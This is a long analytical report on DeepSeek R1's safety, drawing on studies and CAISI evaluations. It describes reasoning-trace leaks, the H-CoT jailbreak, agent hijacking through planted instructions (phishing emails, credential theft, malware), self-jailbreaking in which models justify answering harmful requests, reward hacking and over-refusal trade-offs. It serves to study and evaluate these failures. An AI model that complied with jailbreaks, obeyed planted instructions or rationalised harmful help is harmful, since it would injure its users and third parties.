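|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 41.1% | 49.0% |
| Safe | Unsafe | 1.7% | 6.5% |
| Unsafe | Safe | 22.4% | 8.1% |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 34.8% | 36.5% |

On direct requests, about 35% of the responses with a safe answer had an unsafe reasoning trace. Counting those responses as unsafe raises the unsafe rate from 36.5%, based on answers alone, to 58.9%.

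The figures pool seven models, and the full R1 was much safer than the others on direct requests. In the same study's main test, 84.7% of the full R1's responses to these requests were safe, compared with 19% to 55% for the distilled models. The pooled figures therefore probably overstate how often the full R1 leaks harmful material when answering direct requests.

A company that offers R1 to customers can limit the leak by hiding the reasoning trace, but anyone who runs the published weights can read all of it.

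### Where does R1 decide to refuse?

Jiang and colleagues found that an unsafe trace was followed by an unsafe answer 61% of the time on direct requests and 82% of the time under jailbreaks, compared with 4% and 12% after a safe trace. This does not prove that the trace causes the answer, since a request R1 is inclined to answer could produce both an unsafe trace and an unsafe answer.

Zhou and colleagues read R1's traces and concluded that the reasoning usually determines whether the final answer is safe. R1 refused when the trace classified the request as unacceptable, and answered when the trace classified it as acceptable or didn't mention safety. They found three kinds of failure under jailbreaks: the trace identified the danger but R1 helped anyway, the jailbreak caused the trace to misclassify a harmful request as harmless, or the trace didn't mention safety at all.

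*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) tested the link between reasoning and safety in four small open models, including two distilled versions of R1 (DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B). For each of 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts, each model wrote five reasoning traces, and the researchers then sampled five final answers from each trace.

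Yamaguchi and colleagues found that, for some prompts in all four models, some reasoning traces always led to refusal and others always led to compliance. Fixing the trace substantially reduced the variation in outcomes overall. If a model settled on refusing before it started to reason, the choice of trace should make no difference.

To find where in the trace the outcome became settled, they then cut traces off after each sentence, had the model finish the response ten times from each cut, and checked how much the results still varied. They used 32 prompts per model for which the outcome depended heavily on the trace. In the distilled Llama model, most of the variation disappeared early, often after the first sentence. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, it declined more gradually.

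Small differences in the first sentence could determine whether a model refused or complied. For one request about identity theft, Yamaguchi and colleagues had the distilled Llama model continue from several opening sentences with similar meanings. They scored the answers from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance. One opening averaged 0.98 and another 0.00. The distilled Qwen model had similar scores for the same two openings, 1.00 and 0.13, perhaps because both models had learned from R1's examples.

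The full R1 may follow the same pattern, since it wrote many of those examples, but the study did not test it. Unlike the distilled models, R1 also went through a harmlessness stage, which could have made its refusals depend less on how a reasoning trace begins.

*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) later found that whether a model refuses or answers may be largely predictable even before the first sentence of its reasoning. The researchers trained a simple classifier on the internal states of four open reasoning models at the first token of the trace. Given one request that a model went on to refuse and one that it answered, the classifier ranked them correctly 84% to 95% of the time. Predictions based only on the first word were much less accurate. These main tests did not include R1.

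Ri and colleagues also found that the outcome rarely changed after the first 20% of a trace. Some traces seemed to alternate between reasons to help and reasons to refuse, but 71% to 92% of these shifts had no statistically significant effect on the answer.

The two studies are compatible because a model can lean strongly towards one outcome before it starts writing, while the trace still determines the outcome in close cases. Yamaguchi and colleagues chose close cases for their sentence-by-sentence test, whereas the averages from Ri and colleagues also include many requests whose outcome was never in doubt. Both studies found that outcomes can settle early, so a long trace does not necessarily mean that the model spent long deliberating about safety.

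### H-CoT, an attack on the reasoning

In February 2025, a team from Duke University published H-CoT ("hijacking chain-of-thought"), an attack that targets a model's safety reasoning. They tested it with 50 requests in ten high-risk categories, already disguised as legitimate questions.

The fall in refusals from 98% to under 2%, which news reports often use to summarise the result, is for OpenAI's models. Cyber Security News' *Research Jailbreaked OpenAI o1/o3, DeepSeek-R1, & Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking Models* gives these figures after listing all the models, without specifying which one they describe. In The Register, Claburn and Lyons quote the researchers as saying that rejection rates for the o1 and o3 series fell below 2% "in some cases".

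R1's refusal rate was much lower than o1's even before the attack. According to Intelligibberish's *The Feature That Makes AI Models 'Think'* (2026), R1 refused about 20% of the requests without the attack, or roughly 10 of the 50, and fewer with it. This figure is less certain than o1's because it comes from a secondary account.

The H-CoT attack lowered R1's refusal rate by at most about 20 percentage points, compared with about 96 for o1. R1 already answered most of these requests without the attack, so the results are better evidence that attackers can undermine o1's reasoning than that R1's reasoning makes R1 unsafe. The o1 result also depends on when the researchers ran the test. Claburn and Lyons report that updates to o1 had weakened its security, which the researchers thought might be due to competition with R1 on performance and cost.

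H-CoT is easy to confuse with *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, an October 2025 paper on a different attack. That paper's headline success rates of 94% to 100% are for models from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, not R1.

### Does longer reasoning weaken refusals?

In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) tested how the length of the reasoning trace affects safety. They varied it from 100 to 16,000 tokens in open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, including distilled versions of R1. Longer traces hardly changed how often the models refused harmful requests in their final answers, but safety fell by 20% to 40% when the researchers judged only the traces.

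They explain the decline with a simple probability argument. If every token has at least a chance p of being harmful, the chance that a trace of L tokens contains something harmful is at least

1 − (1 − p)ᴸ

If each token has a one in 10,000 chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful token is about 10% in a 1,000-token trace and 63% in a 10,000-token trace. This argument applies better to a secret password, which a model can reveal in a few tokens, than to instructions for a crime, where one harmful word is of little use. The risk per token may also drop to almost nothing once a model has begun to refuse. Wu, Xiang and colleagues themselves caution that harmful text in a trace is not always a practical danger.

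In *Output Length Effect on DeepSeek-R1's Safety in Forced Thinking* (2025), Li, Li and colleagues at the AI safety company HydroX AI studied R1 under attack. They made R1 start every response with a reasoning trace and limited the response to 256, 512 or about 8,000 tokens. The company's own judge model rated each response from 0 (least safe) to 1 (safest).

Shorter responses tended to be less safe overall, but the effect of length depended on the attack. Against some attacks, longer responses were safer, which Li and colleagues attribute to added warnings and corrections. Against attacks that used ciphers or several languages, responses became less safe beyond 512 tokens.

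These results are only weak evidence about reasoning. The limit applied to the whole response, so R1 may sometimes have run out of space before it reached an answer. Reasoning's share of the response also fell as the limit rose, so a longer response didn't simply mean more reasoning. R1 had to write a trace every time, so the study doesn't show how it would have behaved without one.

Jiang and colleagues tested R1 models with reasoning traces of different lengths, including none. The models were safest with no reasoning, but forcing them to reason for much longer than usual was also safer than the default. They suggest that a longer trace gives a model more chances to detect and correct a problem. Removing the trace also removes a place where harmful text can appear, so some of the improvement from removing it may not come from better refusals.

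*SafeRBench* (2025) compared Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off, which is a cleaner test because the model stays the same. Reasoning made the mid-sized models safer. They refused more often and gave less usable detail in their answers. But it increased the risk from the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) and the largest (235 billion). R1 is larger still, at 671 billion, but it was trained differently, so the result for the largest Qwen model may not apply to it.

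### Can reasoning make a model safer?

A model that reasons before answering has a chance to recognize a disguised request. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found that the company's o1-preview and o1-mini resisted a variety of attacks better when they used more computing power for reasoning. The researchers had not trained the models against these attacks. There were important exceptions. Wu, Xiang and colleagues note that the study found little benefit for harmful requests, which are the subject of most tests of R1.

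There is also some evidence of a benefit in R1. Zhou and colleagues saw cases in which R1 identified a jailbreak's danger in its trace and then gave a fairly safe answer, and jailbreaks worked less often on R1 than on V3 in their test. Jailbreaks also succeeded less often on the 70-billion-parameter distilled model (74.6%) than on the Llama model it came from (82.1%), although the distilled model was less safe on direct requests. Zhang and colleagues found that R1 refused more risky questions in Chinese than V3 did. However, Marjanović and colleagues asked whether reasoning training harms safety, because R1 did worse on direct requests.

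OpenAI's o1 models also reason before answering, but jailbreaks worked on them far less often than on R1, both in DeepSeek's own test and in the one by Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania. This is the best evidence that reasoning does not have to make a model easy to jailbreak. The comparison is not a fair measure of training, because OpenAI may have had a filter in place, and it hides o1's full trace, so a judge can't mark o1 down for harmful reasoning. But neither advantage suggests that reasoning causes R1's weakness.

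How a model is trained to use its reasoning may affect safety more than whether it reasons. OpenAI trained GPT-OSS-20B to recall safety rules in its trace and apply them to the request, a method called deliberative alignment. DeepSeek describes no such training for R1. Ri and colleagues compared four models with reasoning on and off. With it on, GPT-OSS-20B was more likely to refuse, while the other three were more likely to comply.

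GPT-OSS-20B refused more harmless requests as well as more harmful ones. With reasoning on, it answered 26.5% of the harmful requests and refused 44.9% of the harmless ones. Qwen3-8B answered 86.9% of the harmful requests but refused only 6.0% of the harmless ones. Further training in safety reasoning often led to the same trade-off. One method cut Qwen3-8B's rate of harmful answers to 30.9% but raised its refusals of harmless requests to 44.6%.

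## What did the US government's evaluation find, and have later models done better?

Most of the tests discussed so far concern the January version of R1. On 30 September 2025, the US government published an evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that also covered R1's successors. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Department of Commerce, and is the AI industry's main point of contact in the government for testing.

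President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to study frontier models from China and publish evaluations of them, according to NIST's announcement of the results, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. CAISI must also assess security vulnerabilities and foreign influence that could come from using adversaries' AI systems. Axios reported in *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) that no government agency had previously published a comprehensive assessment of DeepSeek against leading US models.

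CAISI compared R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 with four US models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, some public and some private ones it had built with universities and other federal agencies. Thirteen measured performance. The evaluation also covered jailbreaks, agent hijacking and how often the models repeated misleading claims favoured by the Chinese Communist Party. Of these, the jailbreak test bears most directly on whether a model has learned to refuse harmful requests.

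### The jailbreak test

R1-0528, which NIST describes as DeepSeek's most secure model, responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests when CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique. The US reference models responded to 8%.

The result is more serious because the requests were "overtly malicious". In *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a later report on another Chinese model, CAISI explains that it gives its cybersecurity requests a clearly stated malicious or unauthorised purpose because many such tasks also have legitimate uses. If CAISI followed the same principle in 2025, hardly any of the requests could have been read as innocent.

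Some press reports give different numbers. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that DeepSeek's models complied in 95% to 100% of tests and US models in 5% to 12%. The 8% figure for US models could be an average across that range, but R1-0528's 94% falls just below the DeepSeek range. Ticong may have been describing the other two models or particular kinds of request. NIST's figure is the better one to quote because it is for a named model, though the two accounts differ by only a point.

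NIST's announcement gives no separate jailbreak rate for the original R1. If R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models on this test, R1's rate was between 94% and 100%, which is consistent with both Ticong's range and the 100% that Cisco reported. In that case, the May update reduced the rate by at most six percentage points.

The 94% figure is for R1-0528, and it is weak evidence about the harmlessness stage of R1's training. DeepSeek's published account of that stage describes the January model, and the company has not documented R1-0528's safety training in the same way. V3.1 had separate post-training.

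The announcement also doesn't give the number of requests, the number of attempts at each, how the responses were judged, or how often the model complied with direct requests. The phrase "a common jailbreaking technique" suggests that CAISI used the same technique throughout, whereas Cisco's algorithm searched for a new prompt for each request. If so, CAISI's result is closer to what someone could achieve by copying a known jailbreak, and 94% is a very high rate for so little effort.

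*FlagEval Findings Report* found a much lower jailbreak rate for the same version of the model, 39.6%. One likely reason is that some of FlagEval's jailbreaks were weaker. Another is that FlagEval's scoring method gives little credit to useless answers, while CAISI's rate counts requests to which the model "responded". CAISI pointed out in 2026 that a jailbroken model may respond without providing useful information. Ticong does describe the DeepSeek answers as detailed, but gives no measure of how detailed they were.

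### The comparison with gpt-oss

Of the four US models, OpenAI's gpt-oss is the fairest comparison for R1 because its weights are also public. Anyone can run either model without a filter, so a difference in their results reflects the models themselves.

GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Opus 4 are closed models whose weights are not public, and their developers may add filters. Ticong therefore can't be right that CAISI ran all the models from local weights. In its 2026 assessment, CAISI ran the Chinese models on its own servers from downloaded weights, but reached OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud services. It left the US developers' filters on for the safeguard tests. If CAISI did the same in 2025, part of the gap between 94% and 8% came from filters.

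NIST's announcement does not give a separate figure for gpt-oss, but the 8% average for the US models limits how badly it could have done. If that is a simple average of all four models, gpt-oss complied with at most 32% of the requests (4 × 8%), even if the three closed models never complied. If Ticong's range of 5% to 12% gives the rates for individual models, the limit is 12%. Either way, gpt-oss resisted the technique far better than R1-0528, without needing a filter. This reasoning fails if CAISI left gpt-oss out of the average.

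Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, calls the larger version of gpt-oss "hilariously easy to jailbreak", though he gives no test results. Ri and colleagues found that the smaller version answered 26.5% of harmful requests with its reasoning switched on. These claims don't necessarily conflict with CAISI's result, because a model can resist one common jailbreak and fail against others.

### Agent hijacking

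CAISI also tested the models as agents, which are language models that can use tools, such as an email account or a command line, to carry out a task. In agent hijacking, an attacker plants instructions in data the agent will read, so that it abandons its user's task.

CAISI's January 2025 technical post, *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, explains why this works. An agent usually receives its developer's instructions and outside data, such as the text of an email, as a single input with no firm separation between them.

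For the experiments in that post, CAISI used AgentDojo, a testing framework from ETH Zurich that simulates an office workspace, travel booking, the messaging service Slack and banking. In each scenario, the user asks for something legitimate, such as a summary of some emails, and the data contains an attack that directs the agent to a second, malicious task. The agent counts as hijacked if it completes the malicious task. CAISI added tasks that required the agent to run a program from an untrusted address, send the user's files to a stranger or write a phishing email to everyone the user was due to meet.

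In the September evaluation, agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow the malicious instructions as agents built on US frontier models. NIST reports that hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and handed over login credentials, all in a simulated environment.

Press accounts give some of the underlying rates. The phishing figures come from Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*, a secondary source that deserves less weight than NIST's own announcement.

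| Malicious task | DeepSeek model | DeepSeek's rate | US rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending two-factor login codes to an attacker | R1 | 37% | 4% | Ticong |
| Sending phishing emails | V3.1 | 48% | 0% (leading US model) | Daily Security Review |

Ticong writes only "DeepSeek R1", which could mean either version. The hijacking rates matter because a ratio of 12 could describe 6% against 0.5% or 96% against 8%. If the press figures are right, hijacking DeepSeek's agents worked often enough to be a practical danger. The jailbreak rates of 94% and 8% also differ by a factor of about 12, so the two findings are easy to confuse.

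The US models' low rates depend on the attacks that CAISI tried, so a US model that resisted them may still be vulnerable to new or repeated attacks. In the January experiments, the strongest existing attack hijacked an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed attacks specifically for that model, and the best of these succeeded 81% of the time. On a set of five malicious tasks, the average success rate also rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25.

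### Why hijacking is different from harmlessness

A jailbreak test measures whether a model will help a user who wants something harmful. In a hijacking test, the user wants something harmless, and the agent has to recognise that it should follow the user's instructions rather than those of a third-party attacker.

Many hijacking tasks, such as CAISI's example of sending an innocuous email to an untrusted recipient, would be acceptable if the user had asked for them. People routinely forward login codes and share files, and a model that refused these requests would be less useful. Training a model to recognise dangerous subjects would not teach it to notice when such an instruction came from someone other than the user.

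Refusing harmful requests and resisting hijacking are overlapping skills. Phishing is harmful whoever requests it, so an agent with strong harmlessness training might refuse to write the emails even if it mistook the attacker's instructions for its user's. But DeepSeek describes R1's safety reward model as scoring responses to questions, and mentions no training against instructions planted in data. R1's hijacking rate is therefore mainly evidence that DeepSeek had not solved that separate problem, rather than further proof, alongside the jailbreak results, that the harmlessness stage failed.

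### Does the political framing undermine the results?

The government presented the evaluation as part of a contest with China. In NIST's announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described it as comparing "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed American AI "dominates". According to Axios, Representative Darin LaHood hoped the report would build support for a bill to ban DeepSeek on government devices.

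Hartford, who develops models without safety restrictions, called the report a "political hit piece". He objected that CAISI used private benchmarks that outsiders can't reproduce, left out early US models and other open models, and did not clearly distinguish between using DeepSeek's service and running its weights. He also stressed that the report contains no evidence of spyware or backdoors in the weights, although some people online had claimed that it did.

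Hartford accepts the main jailbreak finding, that DeepSeek's models are easier to jailbreak than US models with heavy safety training. He suggests this is because DeepSeek spent less on safety.

The objection to private benchmarks has some merit, because outsiders can't check whether the requests were fair or the judge was accurate. Keeping the requests private prevents developers from training their models on them, but CAISI could have addressed part of the problem by having independent researchers check a sample.

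CAISI did compare DeepSeek's models with another open model, gpt-oss, contrary to Hartford's claim. But he is right that the choice of models matters. In Cisco's test, Llama 3.1 405B did almost as badly as R1, and GPT-4o did not do much better. If CAISI had chosen those models, the gap might have been much smaller. Its result shows that DeepSeek's models were far easier to jailbreak than four recent US models, three of which came out more than six months after the original R1. The comparison is fairer for V3.1, which DeepSeek released in the same month as GPT-5 and gpt-oss.

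His distinction between DeepSeek's service and the published weights matters for privacy, since a model running on someone's own computer does not need to send their data to China. But people who run R1 themselves have less protection against jailbreaks, because they lose DeepSeek's risk control system, which reduced unsafe answers under jailbreaks from 85.9% to 4.3% in the company's own test.

DeepSeek's in-house result is the best reason to believe CAISI's figure, because DeepSeek had no motive to make R1 look weak and its rate for R1 without filters is close to CAISI's for R1-0528. Several university groups also found high rates. The 8% for US models is less certain because it depends more on which models and attacks CAISI chose and on whether filters were on. In DeepSeek's own jailbreak test, older US models gave unsafe answers between 12% and 30% of the time.

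CAISI has also published or contributed to findings that reflect poorly on US models or well on Chinese ones. Its January 2025 experiments showed how easily a leading US model could be hijacked. OpenAI says CAISI found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent and combined them with a hijacking attack to get past the product's protections. CAISI (2026) found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper to run than a comparable US model on five of seven benchmarks, although NIST's announcement the year before had emphasised that DeepSeek's models cost more. Lutnick's language is a reason to be careful with the report's broader conclusions about foreign AI, but there is little sign that politics distorted the measurement for R1-0528.

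### Later DeepSeek models

Results for DeepSeek's later models vary widely. *ForesightSafety Bench*, a 2026 set of safety tests, covers V3.2 and a variant called V3.2-Speciale. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) reports these rates of harmful answers:

| Model | Without an attack | With jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.33% | 9.60% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 11.67% | 45.33% |

V3.2's rate under jailbreaks was slightly lower than that of Alibaba's Qwen3-max (11.07%). Speciale's rate was almost five times V3.2's, even though the two share a version number. A buyer or regulator therefore can't assume that a result for one DeepSeek model applies to a closely related one.

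These tests did not include R1, so they can't show how much DeepSeek improved. They also don't show that V3.2 is hard to jailbreak, because an average over a fixed set of attacks can hide a single attack that works nearly every time.

*Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026), published by the research organisation FAR.AI in May, found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every direct request but that 98% to 100% of attacks on it succeeded. R1 had answered 30% of direct HarmBench requests in the test by Marjanović and colleagues. The two tests used different requests, but the gap is large enough to suggest that DeepSeek has made real progress in teaching its models to refuse plain requests, though it has not made those refusals hold up under attack.

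A successful jailbreak also has greater consequences now that DeepSeek's models are more capable. CAISI judged V4 Pro to be about as capable as GPT-5 and roughly eight months behind the leading US models. That evaluation covered only capability and cost, but CAISI tested V4's security and safeguards as part of its assessment of GLM-5.2.

### GLM-5.2

The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with open weights on 16 June 2026, and CAISI completed its assessment on 8 July. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 and two other Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6, without adding filters. It concluded that GLM-5.2 was potentially more robust against jailbreaks and agent hijacking than the other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated.

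For the jailbreak test, CAISI wrote 30 malicious cybersecurity requests. It sent each one directly, then tried 30 public jailbreaks and reported the result for the one that worked best against each model. Language models graded the answers, and CAISI counted only those that fully complied. It also measured how much relevant detail each answer contained.

This counting rule can give a lower success rate than Cisco's. Suppose three jailbreaks each work on a different third of the requests. Cisco's rule would give a success rate of 100%, because at least one jailbreak works on each request, while CAISI's would give 33%, because no single jailbreak works on more than a third. The sample is also small, so a model that complied with none of the 30 requests could still have a true compliance rate as high as about 12%.

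GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests, with or without a jailbreak. The best jailbreak tended to make its answers less detailed, so attacks that affected the model often gave the attacker nothing useful. In biology, GLM-5.2 answered fewer sensitive questions than the other Chinese models but many more than the US models, which had their developers' filters on.

CAISI also tested GLM-5.2 with 31 public hijacking attacks. It used one set of scenarios to choose the best attack for each malicious task and type of data, then tested the chosen attacks on another set. None of them hijacked GLM-5.2. When CAISI used an automated system to develop new attacks, GLM-5.2 seemed to withstand more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed US models.

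These results suggest that models with open weights or a Chinese developer need not be easy to jailbreak. But they apply only to attacks through prompts, and CAISI warns that people who run an open-weight model themselves can remove its refusals in other ways.

CAISI also gave GLM-5.2 ten multi-step tasks that involved developing working exploits for software vulnerabilities, and the model refused none of them. Unlike the requests behind R1-0528's 94%, these tasks had no overtly malicious framing. A model can therefore do well on the jailbreak test and still help with work that an attacker would find valuable.

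## How much of the weakness can be put down to the harmlessness stage?

The published tests were run on the finished R1. Measuring the effect of the harmlessness stage would require comparing the model before and after it, so a high attack success rate alone can't show that the stage failed.

In DeepSeek's own test, bare R1 gave unsafe answers to 25.2% of direct questions and 85.9% of jailbroken ones. The table below gives three invented sets of rates for the model before its last training stage. Any of them could have led to these results, but each would mean something different about the training.

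| Direct, before | Jailbroken, before | Effect of the last stage |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 95% | R1 learned to handle most direct requests safely, but few jailbreaks |
| 25% | 86% | None |
| 15% | 60% | R1 became less safe |

### The missing before-and-after test

DeepSeek had the model it needed for this comparison. The expanded version of *DeepSeek-R1* calls the model as it stood just before the last stage "Dev3" and compares its scores with the finished R1's on tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding and other skills, but gives no safety scores for it. Outsiders can't make this comparison because DeepSeek released the weights of R1, the six distilled models and R1-Zero, an earlier experimental model, but not those of Dev3.

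Comparing Dev3's safety scores with R1's would still have shown the effect of the whole last stage, which also included reasoning and helpfulness training. To isolate the effect of the harmlessness training, DeepSeek would have needed a third model put through the same stage without the harmlessness questions.

### What Chinese SimpleQA shows

DeepSeek linked one change in R1's scores to safety training. On Chinese SimpleQA, Dev3 answered 66.9% of questions correctly and the finished R1 answered 63.7%. The January 2025 version of the paper put R1's score without safety training at over 70%.

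These figures are slightly inconsistent, because Dev3 had not been through the last stage and still scored below 70%. Perhaps the safety training lowered the score by at least 6 points and the rest of the last stage raised it by at least 3. Or DeepSeek may have calculated its figure by excluding the questions R1 refused. If R1 refused 9% of the questions, its score on the rest would be 63.7 / 0.91, or 70%. The figure would then be an estimate, not the score of a model DeepSeek had trained.

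On either reading, the stage probably made R1 refuse more often, so it is hard to argue that 400 steps were too few to change R1's behaviour at all. But refusing more factual questions doesn't show that R1 also became more likely to refuse to help with crimes.

The change may also have been mostly in Chinese. R1 scored higher than V3 on the English SimpleQA (30.1% against 24.9%) but lower on the Chinese test. This is only a hint, since the two tests contain different questions, though it agrees with Ying and colleagues' finding that R1 was far more cautious in Chinese than in English. One possible reason is that the safety training dealt more with subjects that are sensitive in China than with dangerous ones.

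### Comparing R1 with models that skipped the stage

Without scores for Dev3, the next best evidence comes from R1's relatives. Each comparison has its own problems:

| Compared with R1 | What else differs | Safety results |
|---|---|---|
| Dev3 | Reasoning and helpfulness training in the last stage | None from DeepSeek |
| R1-Zero | All fine-tuning, and the helpfulness training | Not in DeepSeek's safety tables |
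| Distilled models | Base model, size and all reinforcement learning | Several outside tests |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Nearly everything after the base model, including V3's own safety training | DeepSeek's tests and several outside ones |

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from the same base model as R1, but used only reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct answers and the required format and none for safety. Comparing the two models would therefore show the combined effect of everything in R1's training that could have taught it to refuse. R1-Zero's weights are public, so anyone with enough hardware could run the comparison. The results would need careful judging, because R1-Zero's answers are hard to read and sometimes mix languages.

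Outside researchers have tested the distilled models much more. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, R1 was about 6 percentage points safer than its 70-billion-parameter distilled version on direct requests, but jailbreaks succeeded about equally often on both. Jiang and colleagues found a gap of about 30 points or more on direct requests.

This is the pattern to expect if the stage taught R1 to refuse direct requests but not jailbreaks. It is weak evidence, though, because R1 started from a base model, while the distilled model started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to refuse harmful requests. The distilled model may have kept some of Meta's safeguards, in which case comparing it with R1 would understate the stage's effect on R1.

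If the stage achieved less than DeepSeek hoped, there are four likely reasons, and more than one could apply. Reasoning training may have made R1 less likely to refuse, the base model and reused data may have been weak to begin with, the stage may have been too small, or it may have covered direct requests but not jailbreaks. Marjanović and colleagues find R1's harmful answers unsurprising because it "has not undergone extensive safety training", but they also think its poor results compared with V3's raise questions about reasoning training.

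### Did reasoning training wear away refusals?

Reasoning training can make smaller models much more likely to give harmful answers. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) compared open reasoning models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters with the models they were trained from, using the 313 direct requests in StrongREJECT. The original models gave harmful answers less than 5% of the time, and the reasoning models did so 60% to 95% of the time. GPT-5 judged only the final answers, and the threshold was low, since even vague guidance counted as harmful.

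One of the models, s1.1-7B, had learned to reason from only about 1,000 science, mathematics and puzzle problems, none of which encouraged it to help with crimes. But in its reasoning traces, the model would often write that a request was harmful and then justify answering anyway, for instance by assuming that the user had a legitimate purpose. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking. It accounted for between 20% and 60% of the harmful answers, depending on the model.

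The models could still recognize harmful requests. In more than 85% of the self-jailbreaking cases, they correctly described the request as harmful or illegal in the trace. When the researchers asked the models whether the requests were safe, the models classified 95% to 99% of them as unsafe.

To test whether the justifications mattered, the researchers took 102 hand-checked cases and replaced each justifying sentence with a new one from the same model that contained no justification. They then measured the model's internal activity along two directions, one associated with compliance and the other with perceiving a request as harmful. The original sentences raised the compliance score by 3.1 on average and lowered the perceived-harm score by 2.9. The replacements changed neither score by more than 0.2. Shifting the model's activity back towards perceived harm also restored many refusals.

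This study tested two distilled versions of R1, but not the full model. It is unclear how often the models they were built from refused harmful requests before distillation. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, which are not the "Instruct" versions that Alibaba and Meta trained as chat assistants. The evidence from s1.1-7B is easier to interpret because it was built from an Instruct model.

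The same doubt applies to a much larger study from Huawei. In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026) tested 32 open models from 13 families, using 56 jailbreak techniques and 4.6 million requests. They ranked the distilled R1 models among the three most vulnerable families and found them consistently less safe than their base models. But of the six distilled models from January 2025, only the 70-billion-parameter one started from an Instruct model. Zhou and colleagues found that model less safe than the original Llama on direct requests but more resistant to jailbreaks.

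The order of R1's training also limits this explanation. DeepSeek restarted from the base model partway through, so the reasoning training before the restart could not have damaged refusals that R1 learned after it. The damage could plausibly have come later, during the 1,300 steps of reasoning problems at the start of the last stage, since Yong and Bach found self-jailbreaking in a 14-billion-parameter model whose reasoning training consisted only of reinforcement learning. If the damage happened then, the harmlessness training had to repair it before improving on what R1 had learned from fine-tuning.

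There is also evidence against erosion. R1 refused more risky Chinese questions than V3 in the test by Zhang and colleagues. The three safest models in the Huawei study were all reasoning models, two from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family and one from Alibaba's Qwen family. Li, Zhen and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models safer because it lets them reflect. Their ranking can't separate the effect of reasoning from that of the safety training those models received, and the distilled R1 models reason too. But it shows that a reasoning model can still refuse unsafe requests if its developer trains it well.

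Erosion could therefore reasonably explain some of R1's harmful answers to direct requests, where several tests found it less safe than V3. It explains less of R1's weakness to jailbreaks, because most outside tests found V3 about as easy to jailbreak, or easier.

### Were the base model and the reused data already weak?

R1 and V3 share a base model and some fine-tuning data. Outside researchers used jailbreaks to get harmful answers from V3 at least 66% of the time, so R1's vulnerability to jailbreaks may come partly from what the two models have in common.

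The base model can't explain R1's answers to direct requests, though. V3 safely handled nearly all of Marjanović and colleagues' requests about drugs and chemical and biological weapons, so a model trained from this base can evidently learn to refuse them.

The reused data is a more likely cause. If the portions of V3's fine-tuning data that DeepSeek reused left out most of V3's refusals, R1 had few of them to learn from. The 600,000 reasoning examples in the same dataset probably contained few or no refusals, because DeepSeek kept only correct solutions.

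*DeepSeek-R1* also describes how the company wanted R1 to think. For some non-reasoning examples, DeepSeek had V3 write a reasoning trace before answering. V3 was supposed to begin the trace by considering who the user was, their situation and their needs, including unstated ones. People then checked the outputs for accuracy.

This is a sensible way to approach ordinary questions. But with a harmful request, a model that speculates about the user's situation may assume an innocent one, which is one of the most common forms of self-jailbreaking that Yong and Bach describe. The connection is speculative, since neither paper tests whether these instructions affected R1's refusals.

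### Was the stage too small?

R1 probably trained on no more than about 2,000 harmlessness questions. Other researchers have restored refusals with far fewer, so that number may not have been too small, even for a model of R1's size.

Yong and Bach retrained s1.1-7B from the original Qwen model, adding 50 safety examples to the 1,000 reasoning problems. The examples came from STAR-1, a dataset in which a model reasons about a request using written safety policies before it answers. The rate of harmful answers on StrongREJECT fell from 80.2% to 4.9%. Scores on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and MATH-500, a mathematics test, did not get worse. For a Llama model trained the same way, the rate of harmful answers fell from 81.7% to 8.1%.

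DeepSeek's harmlessness questions probably outnumbered those 50 examples by at least 18 to 1. There are three reasons not to conclude that R1 had more than enough:

- The 50 examples made up nearly 5% of the training data for s1.1. If the share matters more than the number, DeepSeek would have needed about 40,000 safety examples in its fine-tuning set of 800,000.
- The Qwen model could already refuse, so the examples only had to preserve that behaviour during reasoning training. R1 started from a base model and had to learn it.
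- Fine-tuning shows a model what a good refusal looks like. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning could only reinforce refusals that R1 already wrote some of the time.

DeepSeek attributes the shortness of this stage to reward hacking. Cost is unlikely to be the reason, because a few hundred more steps would have cost little compared with the base model. DeepSeek puts the computing for R1 at 41,000 GPU hours, or $82,000 at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, excluding the base model, R1-Zero and the $10,000 it spent on creating fine-tuning data.

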